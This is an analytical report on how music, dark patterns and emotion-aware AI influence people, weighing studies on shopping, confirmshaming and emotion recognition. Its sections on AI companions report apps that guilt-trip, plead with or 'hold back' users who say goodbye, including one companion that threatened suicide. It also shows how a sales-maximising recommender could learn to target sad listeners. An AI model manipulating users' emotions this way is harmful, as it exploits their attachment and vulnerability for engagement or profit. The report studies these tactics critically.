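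No version of the music significantly affected conversion or how people paid. Lehr takes this as support for the theory that music has no effect on online shoppers, but the results don't justify a conclusion that broad. Visitors can only respond to music if their sound is on, and music inside a product video is different from music that plays while someone browses. Still, the experiment recorded the behavior of ordinary visitors who did not know they were being studied.

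Experiments with volunteers can give a very different impression. Doucé, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Crossmodal Congruency Between Background Music and the Online Store Environment*, recruited 239 people through Facebook and sent them to the website of the clothing chain H&M. Some had to put together an outfit for a night out for at most 200 euros, while others looked for inspiration and could add anything they liked to the basket. They heard an instrumental version of either "Dancing in the Moonlight" or "Get Lucky", or no music. An earlier group had rated "Dancing in the Moonlight" as closer to the feel of the site.

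Among shoppers looking for inspiration, music roughly doubled the value of the average basket, from 70 euros without music to 127 euros with "Get Lucky" and 143 euros with "Dancing in the Moonlight". Those shopping for an outfit chose clothes worth between 112 and 127 euros, with no significant difference between conditions, but "Get Lucky" made them enjoy the site less.

The volunteers didn't have to pay for what they put in the basket, and music may have made them take part more enthusiastically. An effect of 100% among people who aren't spending money is weak evidence of what would happen at a real checkout, and Lehr's results suggest that the effect might disappear there. The difference between browsing and searching for something specific is more believable, because a person with a task and a budget has less room to be influenced.

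### What the pooled studies measured

*Setting the tone with the tune* (Garlin and Owen, 2006) pooled 148 effects from 32 studies of background music and found small to moderate effects. The outcomes included how long people stayed, how they felt, and a category called "value returns". Pooling experiments should give a more reliable answer than any single one, but only if they measured the same thing. The overall conclusion that music has a robust effect is therefore not about sales alone.

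The same caution applies to Roschk and colleagues' 2017 analysis, because it combines intentions to buy or come back with actual spending. Only 19 of its effects, covering 3,116 of its 15,621 participants, relate music to this combined measure. Those effects compare music with no music, so they don't show whether slow or fast music sells more.

For that mixed outcome, the average correlation with the presence of music was 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of people who hear music would score higher than the average person who hears none, compared with 50% if music had no effect. The effect is small and can't be converted into a percentage change in sales. Results varied more between studies than chance would explain, from slightly negative to fairly strong. Music had a bigger effect on satisfaction, with a correlation of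 0.23, so shops may find it easier to please customers with music than to sell them more. It had no significant effect on arousal.

The average correlation in the pooled studies was 0.17 in real shops and restaurants and 0.08 in simulated ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Simulated settings therefore didn't appear to exaggerate the effect. The average for online settings was only 0.02, based on three simulated studies.

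Unpublished failures are a bigger worry. Of the 66 studies, 64 were journal articles, and journals have tended to prefer positive results. Roschk and colleagues calculate that it would take 314 missing studies with no effect to make the 0.13 statistically insignificant, far more than are likely to have gone unpublished. But that calculation only tests whether missing studies could account for the whole effect. Far fewer could mean that the true average is half as large.

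*A meta-analysis of the effects of music in tourism and hospitality settings* (Trompeta, Karantinou and colleagues, 2022) pooled 209 effects from 56 studies and concluded that the design of the music mattered more than whether any was played. Yet Malcman and colleagues report that tempo, the feature researchers have studied most in restaurants, had no significant effect on total spending.

### How much, and for whom?

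A business that changes its music should probably expect sales to change by a few per cent at most. The gains of 8% and 9% are from a crowded shop and from a comparison with deliberately unsuitable songs, so neither is a good estimate for an ordinary shop on an ordinary day. The large tests that found no effect don't rule out a small benefit. A chain like the Dutch one would need many more shops, or sales that vary much less between shops, to detect a change of 2 or 3%.

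How much people like the music may matter more than how fast it is. In Herrington's supermarket study, shoppers who liked the music more spent more time and money, but tempo and volume were related to neither. Trompeta and colleagues likewise found much stronger effects for features based on customers' preferences than for physical ones. But researchers can't randomly assign shoppers to like a playlist, so the link between liking and spending may not be causal. Shoppers who enjoy a shop's music may be the kind of people the shop was designed for, and they might have spent more there even without the music.

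The evidence on how music affects men's and women's spending is contradictory. In the studies Roschk and colleagues pooled, the effect on intentions and spending was 0.17 in samples with fewer women and almost zero in samples with more, though the second figure comes from only three studies. In the Swedish experiment on staff's choice of music, the fall in sales was in women's clothing.

People who are browsing are probably easier to influence than people with a list. This would fit the volunteers on the H&M site and, if the member measure captures what Krywuczky and colleagues think it does, the loyal customers in the Dutch shops. It would also explain why the extra spending in Oslo went on additional items rather than more expensive versions of things shoppers had already decided to buy.

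Customers who buy an extra item on one visit may not spend more in the long run. The Oslo researchers analysed each basket separately, so they couldn't tell whether someone who bought more biscuits on Tuesday bought fewer on Friday. To find out, they would have to follow the same customers for weeks after the music changed, perhaps through their loyalty cards. It would also be useful to know whether music leads people to buy things they later regret, but sales figures can't show this.

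## How strongly do emotional interface designs steer people?

Some emotional interface designs steer people strongly, while others seem to do very little. In one experiment, people who had just said goodbye to a chatbot stayed more than a minute longer if it hinted that it had something else to say. Shaming customers for refusing an offer appears to have a much weaker effect. The largest effects on sign-ups come from designs that hide information or make refusing difficult, which can work without arousing any emotion.

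These designs use different feelings. Confirmshaming, as in case D, uses guilt, while countdown clocks and low-stock messages use the fear of losing a deal. Repeated requests irritate people until some give in. Confetti, winning sounds and streaks (counts of consecutive days using an app) excite people, though a long streak also gives them something to lose. An AI companion that seems hurt when a user leaves, as in case E, relies on the user's attachment to it.

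### How common are they?

In 2019 Arunesh Mathur and colleagues used software to search about 11,000 shopping websites and found dark patterns on just over 11% of them, as Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) report in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. A year later Geronimo and colleagues found at least one dark pattern in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps, with an average of seven per app. Much of that gap probably comes from how Geronimo's group defined dark patterns. They counted any design that seemed to benefit the app instead of the user, which could include an ordinary advert in a free app.

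Both counts mix emotional designs with ones that hide or obstruct, so neither shows how common the emotional ones are. The counts also can't show whether the designs work, because companies may copy one another without testing anything. *A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns* (Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty, 2026) reviews the experiments that test this and concludes that dark patterns significantly change what people do, but by widely varying amounts.

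### Making it hard to refuse

Luguri and Strahilevitz told American adults taking an online survey that they now had an identity theft protection plan. The participants believed their own money was at stake, though nobody paid. The control group could simply accept or decline. A "mild" version recommended accepting and put the refusal behind a button for other options, where people had to state that they did not want to protect their data. An "aggressive" version also made them wait on pages of information and answer a confusing final question.

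In the control group, 11% accepted the plan, compared with 26% of those who saw the mild version and 42% of those who saw the aggressive one. In a presentation to California's privacy regulator, Strahilevitz (2022) also gave adjusted rates of 25% and 37%, which count people who abandoned the survey partway through as refusals. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* reports that people who saw the aggressive version were more than four times as likely to subscribe, but these figures put the ratio at about 3.8, or 3.4 after the adjustment.

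The mild version combined a guilt-inducing refusal with an extra step, so the rise from 11% to 26% could have come from either. A second experiment tested the tactics separately. In the published version (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021), hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Loaded questions, the closest of these tactics to confirmshaming, worked moderately well, as did messages about how many other people had accepted. "Must act now" messages did not increase sign-ups.

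The price of the plan also stopped mattering once the researchers used dark patterns, which suggests that many people were not weighing the offer. Some had probably missed what they were agreeing to, and others may have found accepting less trouble than refusing. Obstruction can annoy people, and the aggressive version did produce a backlash, but annoyance is a side effect here, because even calm people miss information they can't see.

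### Guilt on the refusal button

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) used software to add nine kinds of dark pattern, including confirmshaming, to 55 live websites. They asked 29 people to complete tasks such as ordering a pizza or finding a jacket. One button for refusing news alerts read "Alright, the world's changes have nothing to do with me". The participants did not know what the study was about, and 25 of them thought the added designs belonged to the websites.

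They avoided confirmshaming 85% of the time, compared with 47% for trick wording, 44% for preselected options and 18% for hidden information. The reported margins of error imply about 34 encounters with confirmshaming, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 70% to 94%.

The comparison with hidden information is less fair than it looks. Guo and colleagues counted participants as having fallen for the hidden fee if they never clicked the line that revealed it. But participants were completing an assigned task with none of their own money at stake, so they had little reason to check.

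A bigger problem is that the experiment had no comparison group that saw the same offers with a neutral refusal button. About 15% of people accepted an offer when refusing meant choosing an embarrassing sentence. If 15% would have accepted with a neutral button, the shaming had no effect, but if only 5% would have, it tripled acceptance. The experiment shows that most people can resist confirmshaming, but it doesn't rule out an effect on the rest.

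The interviews suggest why the effect might be weak. Several participants said they closed pop-ups by reflex or barely glanced at the text, so the wording had little chance to make them feel guilty. Another had noticed the "moral pressure" but was used to it. The participants were young, well-educated and shopped online at least once a week, and the researchers had left out extreme shaming language for ethical reasons. Less experienced shoppers might react more strongly, especially to harsher wording on a button.

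Guo and colleagues also gave the tasks to five AI agents, programs that operate a browser for a person. The agents avoided confirmshaming 83% to 97% of the time but avoided hidden information only 8% to 15% of the time. This fits the idea that hidden information works because it goes unnoticed, whatever the shopper's mood.

### Countdown clocks and low stock

The evidence on urgency is mixed. "Must act now" messages had no effect in Luguri and Strahilevitz's study, but Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Koh and Seah in which countdown timers and low-stock messages meaningfully increased purchases, especially among older consumers. The product may explain the difference, because people don't expect a company to run out of identity-theft protection the way a shop can run out of jackets.

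The 2022 article *Dark patterns in online shopping* reports an experiment in which every dark pattern tested made people more inclined to buy a product on impulse. A second experiment tested three ways of protecting shoppers, with uneven results. Both experiments used hypothetical shopping.

Because researchers decide at random who sees a message, they can use hypothetical purchases to show that it changes people's answers, but not to measure how many people would pay. Saying yes to an imaginary product costs nothing, whereas a real customer spends money and can compare prices, abandon the basket or return the product. The same doubt applies to the volunteers who filled baskets on the H&M site without paying.

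Experiments could also underestimate how much a real deadline affects people buying something they badly want, since participants may not worry much about missing an imaginary jacket. But some of the extra sales would come from people who would have bought the jacket a week later anyway. To tell these apart from new purchases, a shop would have to show the countdown clock to a random half of its visitors and track both groups' purchases and returns for about a month.

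### Nagging

Researchers find nagging hard to test because it depends on repetition. Guo and colleagues left it out of their experiment, partly because it has no fixed visual form. They did include pop-up adverts, which people avoided 86% of the time. One participant described instinctively closing anything that pops up, even if it might be useful.

That is good evidence that a single interruption rarely works, but nagging relies on repeated requests. Someone who has refused notifications every day for a week may accept just to make the requests stop, and a 45-minute session is too short to measure that. If each request had a 2% chance of success, about 18% of people would give in within ten requests, assuming their patience stayed the same. Irritation could make them more likely to give in or to delete the app.

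### Confetti, points and streaks

The American trading app Robinhood used to fill the screen with confetti when customers reached milestones such as their first trade. It dropped the feature in 2021 after critics said the confetti made investing feel like a game. The confetti marked the act of trading, regardless of whether the customer made money. Some slot machines similarly play a winning tune after a loss.

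In 2022 the Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian regulator, tested game-like features in a simulated trading app. People who earned points for buying and selling shares made 39% more trades than people who didn't. But points also give people a score to pursue, so this result doesn't show how a burst of confetti alone would affect trading. The participants also weren't risking their savings, which may have made it easier to treat trading as a game.

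Streaks are also common in games. *Upgrading the protection of children from manipulative and addictive strategies in online games* (Crepax and Mühlberg, 2022) lists them alongside daily login rewards, limited-time offers and notifications that call players back. The list shows how many such features designers can combine, but it doesn't measure how strong their effects are. A company could measure a streak's effect by hiding the counter from a random group of users and checking whether they skip more days than other users.

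### What AI companions reply to a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how often this happens by searching past conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". They found at least one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of both those on the wellness app Flourish and those from an earlier study of loneliness. The figure passed 50% in very long conversations, although these also contain more words that might match.

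They then audited six popular companion apps, running 200 conversations on each. In each conversation, the language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers read all 1,200 replies to the farewells, developed a list of six manipulative tactics and sorted the replies by hand. They agreed on nearly every reply.

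The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at something the user would miss, pleaded with the user not to leave, or pressed for an answer. Some described physically holding the user back, and a few continued as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

At least one tactic appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish. The headline figure of 37% is an average that excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31%. No human user was trying to leave in these conversations, although the paper's abstract describes them as "real farewells". The audit set out to measure the apps' replies, which were real.

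The audit can't show that the companies intended any of this. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character whose creator made it possessive will probably object when someone leaves. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the replies come from developers' instructions, training or something else. A company that sees such replies and lets them continue still benefits.

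AI companions can let users leave without argument, as Flourish does. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also did so in a sample dialogue from *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for AI companions, but one dialogue can't show how often it does.

### How long people kept chatting

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4, and then send a goodbye. Jessie replied at random with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

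The table gives the averages. Its last column comes from a separate experiment in which other people read the messages and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the goodbye | Seconds spent after the goodbye | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
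| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads not to be left | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did, and the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper describes the increase as up to 14-fold, which is correct but sounds bigger than it is, because people who got the neutral farewell sent almost nothing. On average, the tactics added about one to three messages and 26 to 82 seconds. Responses also varied widely. After the plea not to leave, the standard deviation was more than twice the average, so many people probably sent nothing while a few sent several messages.

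The hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") was by far the most effective tactic but one of the rarer ones in the audit, while the most common tactic was among the least effective. If companies were tuning these replies to prolong conversations, we would expect them to use the most effective tactics most often. However, the experiment tested only one wording of each tactic, and another wording might have worked better.

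The comparison weakens all five results because the neutral farewell closed the conversation, while most of the others left something open, such as a question or an unfinished thought. People might have answered a friendly, unemotional question too. An extra group whose companion asked what they were having for dinner would have shown how much of the effect was due to emotional pressure.

The participants had also said goodbye only because the researchers told them to, so staying another minute was little trouble. Someone with a real reason to leave might be harder to delay.

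### Curiosity, anger and politeness

People may have stayed longer because they were having a good time. To check, De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they felt when they read Jessie's reply. They then used a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether a feeling accounts for the link between the message and the extra chatting.

Enjoyment did not help explain the effects of any tactic, but curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after every tactic, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because annoyed people sent a quick retort and left.

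A further experiment with 1,160 people compared the hint with a neutral farewell after five or fifteen minutes of conversation, and the hint worked equally well at both points. It raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while the expectation that continuing would be fun stayed between 56 and 58. This is stronger evidence than the mediation analysis, because the researchers randomly assigned the messages but could not assign the feelings. People also rated their feelings after the whole conversation, so some may have been angry about the argument that followed rather than Jessie's first reply.

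Many people who kept typing still intended to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. About 43% of people were polite, even to a companion that had just described grabbing them by the arm. One person offered to come back after eight that evening. Some of what the experiment counts as engagement is therefore people trying to end the conversation politely.

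Guilt explained none of the extra chatting, which seems to count against the worry in case E. But participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and guilt probably matters more to someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

Interviews with such users suggest that it does. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. Another woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved it, and she kept swearing that she did. When a third tried to end the relationship, her companion threatened to kill itself, which frightened her even though she knew it wasn't a person.

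Companions also pressured users who weren't saying goodbye. One man told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was wrong. Others described companions that ended every message with a question, so conversations never reached a natural stopping point.

Interviews with sixteen people can't show how common these experiences are, especially since the researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted online about their AI relationships. The companion that threatened suicide was a user-made character based on a mentally ill character in a book. But the interviews show that some users feel responsible for a companion's feelings, which a 15-minute experiment with an unfamiliar companion could easily miss.

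### What it costs the company

Manipulative farewells might drive away more users than they delay. De Freitas and colleagues tested this by showing 1,137 people a short exchange with a companion app from an invented company. Those who read a plea not to leave or a description of being held back were much more likely to say they would stop using the app. They were also more likely to say they would warn others about it and that the company deserved to be sued.

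The hint had none of these drawbacks. People recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but they were no more inclined to leave because of it. A company that wanted longer conversations would therefore have little commercial reason to avoid the hint, which was the most effective of the five messages. However, the neutral farewell was a rather curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have put some people off and made the other messages' drawbacks look smaller than they are.

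These results also measure intentions about an imaginary app, among people who had read two lines of conversation and had no attachment to the companion. Among the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed about real companions, the one whose companion threatened suicide was afraid to try another AI relationship, while the one whose companion demanded constant reassurance was still with it at the time of her interview.

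## How does an emotion-aware system work, and how well does it read people?

An emotion-aware system guesses a person's mood, acts on the guess, learns from the response and repeats the process. Current systems guess much better than chance and sometimes better than human strangers, but their guesses often don't match what a particular person says they feel. A seller can still make money from such a system, because it only has to improve sales on average.

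### The loop

Melhart, Togelius and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of AI in Games*, describe how a video game can provoke an emotion, sense signs of it, detect the player's state and adapt what comes next. One of their examples is *Nevermind*, a horror game that adds dangers as the player's stress rises. A shop or a music service can use the same loop:

1. The system collects signals. The list in Mohammad (2021), *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, includes facial expressions, gait, skin conductance, breathing, speech and writing. A music app may have only a record of what the person played and skipped.
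2. It infers a state, which could be a label such as "sad", a position on the scales of valence and arousal, or a probability.
3. It chooses an action, such as a song, a message or an offer.
4. It records the response. The person might buy something, skip the song or close the app.
5. It updates its estimates, so that the next choice reflects what happened.

The fifth step only works if the system sometimes tries different actions. If it showed every sad listener the same advert, it would never learn whether another one sold better.

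In case B, the listener asks for songs to lift a low mood, and so supplies both the mood (the second step) and the goal. In case C, the service infers the mood without being asked and chooses the goal itself, though the software could otherwise be identical.

### Choosing whatever sells

Suppose a seller wants the system to maximise sales. Let x stand for the signals it has collected and a for an action it could take. The system estimates P(purchase | x, a), the probability that someone with those signals will buy after that action, and follows a simple rule:

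*Choose the action a with the highest P(purchase | x, a).*

The rule doesn't mention emotion. But if people's moods affect which advert works on them, and the signals are related to their moods, a system that follows the rule can learn to exploit low moods without labelling anyone as sad.

In an invented example, a music service can play either an ordinary advert or one that tells listeners to treat themselves. The table shows the share of listeners who buy.

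| | Sad listeners | Other listeners |
|---|---|---|
| "Treat yourself" advert | 4% | 1% |
| Ordinary advert | 1% | 2% |

Let p be the proportion of sad listeners among people with a given pattern of signals. The "treat yourself" advert sells to 4p + 1(1 − p) per cent of them, or 1 + 3p. The ordinary advert sells to 1p + 2(1 − p) per cent, or 2 − p. The "treat yourself" advert therefore sells to more of them whenever p is above one quarter.

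If half of the people who play slow songs after midnight are sad, the "treat yourself" advert will sell to 2.5% of the whole group and the ordinary one to 1.5%. The system will learn to play the "treat yourself" advert to this group, even though the word "sad" appears nowhere in its code.

This argument is about what such a system could learn, and doesn't show that any particular system has learned it. It also assumes that a person's mood makes a real difference to which advert works on them, and experiments on mood and buying have had mixed results.

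An emotion-aware system's objective matters as much as its mood detector. A music service that used mood signals to maximise the number of listeners who say an hour later that they feel better would make different choices from one that used them to maximise purchases. A company that deleted its mood detector but kept training its system on purchases might still treat sad people differently. To check, it could ask a sample of users how they feel and compare the offers that sad and cheerful users receive.

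### Music that follows a mood, or tries to change it

Streaming services already have much of what they need for mood-based recommendation. According to *MeloTune* (2026), which describes a smartphone music player, Spotify and Apple Music score tracks on qualities including valence and energy, and playlists tagged by mood are routine. The player uses track information, plays, skips and an optional mood entry to predict how a listener's mood will change, and fills the queue accordingly. Its developers knew of no service in use that did the same.

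A simpler method places songs and listeners on the same map of emotions and recommends the songs nearest to the listener. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025) describes one system that keeps updating its estimate of a person's mood from the emotions in the songs they play, so someone who plays three melancholy songs will probably get a fourth. That may be what they want, but it won't cheer them up, and they may not have been sad, since people also play melancholy songs because they like them.

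Slow-changing moods may be more useful to a recommender than passing emotions. In one study the survey covers, information about mood improved predictions, especially when the system knew little about the user, while passing emotions mostly added noise.

Some researchers use signals from the body instead. In *EE-Motion*, Roccotelli, Aghilar and colleagues (2026) built a website that uses live readings from a wearable brain-signal sensor to steer song recommendations. Once a new visitor names a few favourite tracks, the system can start without retraining. The demonstration shows that brain signals can control a playlist, which is easier than showing that they track what the listener feels.

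A system can also respond differently to people in the same home. Atabey, Schafer and Urquhart (2023), in *How do you solve a problem like Alexa?*, imagine a smart speaker that picks up a family quarrel and analyses the stress in each voice. It plays Mozart to calm the father, a gloomy song in his teenage daughter's room and "My Favorite Things" to a frightened four-year-old. The scene is fictional, but they based it on existing and near-future technology.

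Generated music would give a system finer control, because software could change a piece's tempo or key as it played instead of waiting for the next song. Atabey and colleagues cite a program that composes music in real time to target specific emotions and can evoke a wide range of them in listeners.

Laboratory experiments, such as the one with the insurance adverts, have repeatedly used music to put groups of people into different moods. But a change in a group's average mood doesn't guarantee that each listener's mood will change, and the effects of tempo and key are hard to predict.

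Feedback might help, because an adaptive system could detect that a faster tempo wasn't working and change the music in another way. To test this, researchers could record the music a system generates for one listener and play it to another, whose signals don't affect it. Both would hear the same notes, so if the music moved only the first listener towards the target mood, the effect would be due to the adaptation.

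Changing people's moods could also change what they are willing to buy. Atabey and colleagues cite research in which people made happy by music judged probabilities more optimistically, while sad people judged them more pessimistically. A casino would presumably benefit from customers' optimism, and an insurer might benefit from their pessimism.

### How accurate is the inference?

How well an emotion-aware system appears to read people depends heavily on who labels the emotions it is tested against. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) note in *What You Feel Is Not What They See* that most large training datasets contain only outside observers' judgements. A system that scores well against such labels is good at predicting what observers will see in a person, which may differ from what the person feels.

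Models can score well on standard emotion-recognition tests. *Emotion-LLaMAv2 and MMEVerse* (2026) reports 78.9% accuracy for a specialised model on MER-UniBench, a collection of such tests, about 4% better than an earlier model. Scores are lower when models can name any emotion instead of choosing from a short list. On one test of this kind, *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025) reports scores of 54.8% from text, 55.6% from video and 47.2% from audio.

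Real recordings are often incomplete, because people turn away from the camera or mute their microphones. *Face Is Not All You Need* (Jia, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested seven multimodal language models, which process images or sound as well as text, on 2,000 video clips. Some clips were intact, and others had a blurred or hidden face, no sound or no picture. The models had to label each clip as happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear, surprise or neutral.

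The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, had an F1 score of 46.6 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 nano scored 26.2. The F1 score combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Random guessing would score about 14, because the categories were roughly equally common. Several of the models were small or fast versions, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

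Voices helped when faces were unclear. With facial details missing, removing the sound as well cut Gemini's score from 49.8 to 37.3. The models were also better at describing what they could see and hear than at working out the emotion. Qwen3.5-plus, which was itself one of the seven models tested, gave the scores for that comparison, although three human experts gave similar scores on a sample.

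People's own reports are harder to predict. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 American social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Five language models and other people then labelled the same posts. The models' average F1 score was 40. Human readers who shared the age group, gender and race of the post's author scored 32, and those who differed on at least two of these scored 28.

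The 2024 models were mediocre at identifying the emotions in people's posts but still beat human strangers. The writers had an advantage over any reader because they knew what had happened to them that day. One weakness of the study is that it asked the writers which emotions their post expressed, which may differ from what they felt when they wrote it.

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found the same gap in customer-service chats when it compared customers' reports of their emotions with labels from outside readers. Agreement averaged 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Readers often missed admiration, fear and relief. A chatbot trained on such readers' labels would learn to miss these feelings too.

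El-Tawil and colleagues tested models on two collections of recordings in which speakers had rated their own feelings. One contains 273 unscripted monologues, which the speakers rated as soon as they finished. A model trained on podcasts labeled by observers predicted observers' ratings of arousal in these monologues fairly well from the sound of the voice, with an agreement score of 0.48. Its score for the speakers' own arousal ratings was 0.03, which is practically useless. Most models did better on valence, with scores of about 0.26 to 0.34.

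This is partly because the observers and speakers rated the monologues differently, with no agreement on arousal. A person who sounds calm may feel agitated, and a model trained only on listeners' ratings cannot learn to detect this.

The models did much better when people talked about something that mattered to them. A language model's valence predictions scored up to 0.8 on the monologues it rated most personally significant, and near zero on those it rated least significant. Because the same model rated the significance and made the predictions, another team should check the result with human ratings. If it holds, a companion app in which people describe their troubles could detect their emotions far better than a smart speaker used mostly to set timers.

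### Do faces show what people feel?

Some psychologists think that faces are an unreliable guide to emotion, however good the software. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for the common belief that particular facial movements reveal particular emotions, such as a scowl for anger or a pout for sadness. They concluded that people make the expected faces more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from them.

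A pooled analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants found that, on average, people made the expected face in only 19% of emotional episodes. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.32 on average. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett estimates that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. A program that recognised anger only by scowls would therefore miss it about three-quarters of the time.

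A system that reads scowls as anger would also raise false alarms, because people scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Barrett and colleagues point out that most studies don't report how often an expression appears without the emotion it is taken to signal. Two studies of judo fighters illustrate both missed emotions and false alarms. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second produced the kind of smile that supposedly marks genuine happiness. Smiling depended more on whether they were interacting with an audience than on how happy they said they were.

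Posed photographs can hide this problem. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers can't use a posed face to test whether anyone reads emotions accurately, because the person in the picture doesn't feel the emotion. They can only test whether viewers agree about what the face looks like. Even actors don't follow a standard set of faces. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found that they portrayed only three of 13 emotion categories (fear, happiness and surprise) with moderate consistency.

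Defenders of expression research reply that faces can be informative even if expressions don't map simply onto emotions. Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used software to find 16 kinds of expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each tended to occur in particular situations, such as weddings or sports competitions, and the associations were 70% preserved across 12 world regions. But the study measured the situations people were in, not what they felt.

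A later experiment did ask people about their feelings. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short, emotional videos. One person's face only weakly predicted the average feeling about a video among viewers in their country, with a correlation of 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. When the researchers averaged many viewers' expressions, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80, after a correction for sampling error.

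Even these figures may be too favourable for ordinary use, because the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively. Some of the researchers also worked at Hume AI, which develops emotion-sensing technology. Still, the contrast between the results for one face and for many suggests that an advertiser could learn from a few hundred webcams which scene in an advert makes people laugh, yet know little about how any one viewer feels.

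A system might read individuals better if it learned their habits. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* found that, in competitive tennis, the intensity of players' feelings and expressions had a correlation of 0.58 after points they won and 0.64 after points they lost. These figures compare each player with themselves at different moments, so they aren't skewed by some people always being more expressive than others. But a lost point is itself a strong clue about how a player feels, and a shopping app rarely has such a clear one.

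Both sides find a weak link between one person's face and one feeling, and they disagree less about the numbers than about what follows from them. Barrett and colleagues conclude that companies shouldn't claim to detect emotions from faces, and the evidence supports them where a system judges an individual from a face alone. Mohammad, in a more limited defence of the technology, thinks machines can't infer anyone's true emotional state but can sometimes infer enough about it to be useful.

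A seller may consider a system useful simply because it is profitable. The objection to reading faces undermines a company's claim to know that a customer is sad, but a system trained on purchases can still work, because it only needs a signal that helps predict which offer will sell.

### Profiting from a detector that is usually wrong

Suppose 10% of listening sessions are sad, and a detector flags 70% of the sad sessions (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 80% of the others (its specificity). Out of 1,000 sessions, it flags 70 of the 100 sad ones and 180 of the 900 others. Only 70 of its 250 flags, or 28%, are right.

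Most of the flags are wrong because sad sessions are uncommon, so even a modest error rate among the other sessions produces many false alarms. The detector classifies 79% of all sessions correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would classify 90% correctly. The detector's F1 score is 40, the same as the language models' average on the social media posts, though that average covered many emotions.

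The flags are still useful to a seller, because listeners in flagged sessions are almost three times as likely to be sad as the average listener. In the earlier example, the "treat yourself" advert was the better choice whenever more than a quarter of listeners were sad. Listeners are sad in 28% of flagged sessions, just above that threshold, but in only 4% of unflagged sessions, where the ordinary advert is the better choice.

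Over 100,000 sessions, playing the ordinary advert to everyone would produce 1,900 sales. Using the detector would produce 1,930, and a perfect detector would produce 2,200. The imperfect detector achieves only a tenth of the possible gain because the "treat yourself" advert loses sales among the many people the detector flags by mistake.

The detector is more valuable when its mistakes lose fewer sales. If the "treat yourself" advert sold to 1.8% of listeners who weren't sad, instead of 1%, using the detector would raise sales to 2,074. Playing that advert to everyone would produce 2,020 sales, so the detector would be worth using if it cost less than the profit on the extra 54. Melhart and colleagues point out that an adaptive system can make very effective use of an imperfect prediction.

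Poor accuracy in reading emotions limits what a manipulator can do. Farina argues in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that someone who can't recognise emotions accurately can't be sure whether an attempt to manipulate those emotions has worked, but that partial recognition already makes some manipulation possible. A seller who counts purchases can also learn what works on average without knowing whether it worked on any particular person.

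Although 72% of this detector's flags are wrong, it still flags 70% of the sad sessions. Someone who is sad during a session therefore has a 70% chance of hearing the advert that works best on sad people, and the false alarms don't reduce that chance.

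## Have companies used people's moods to sell to them?

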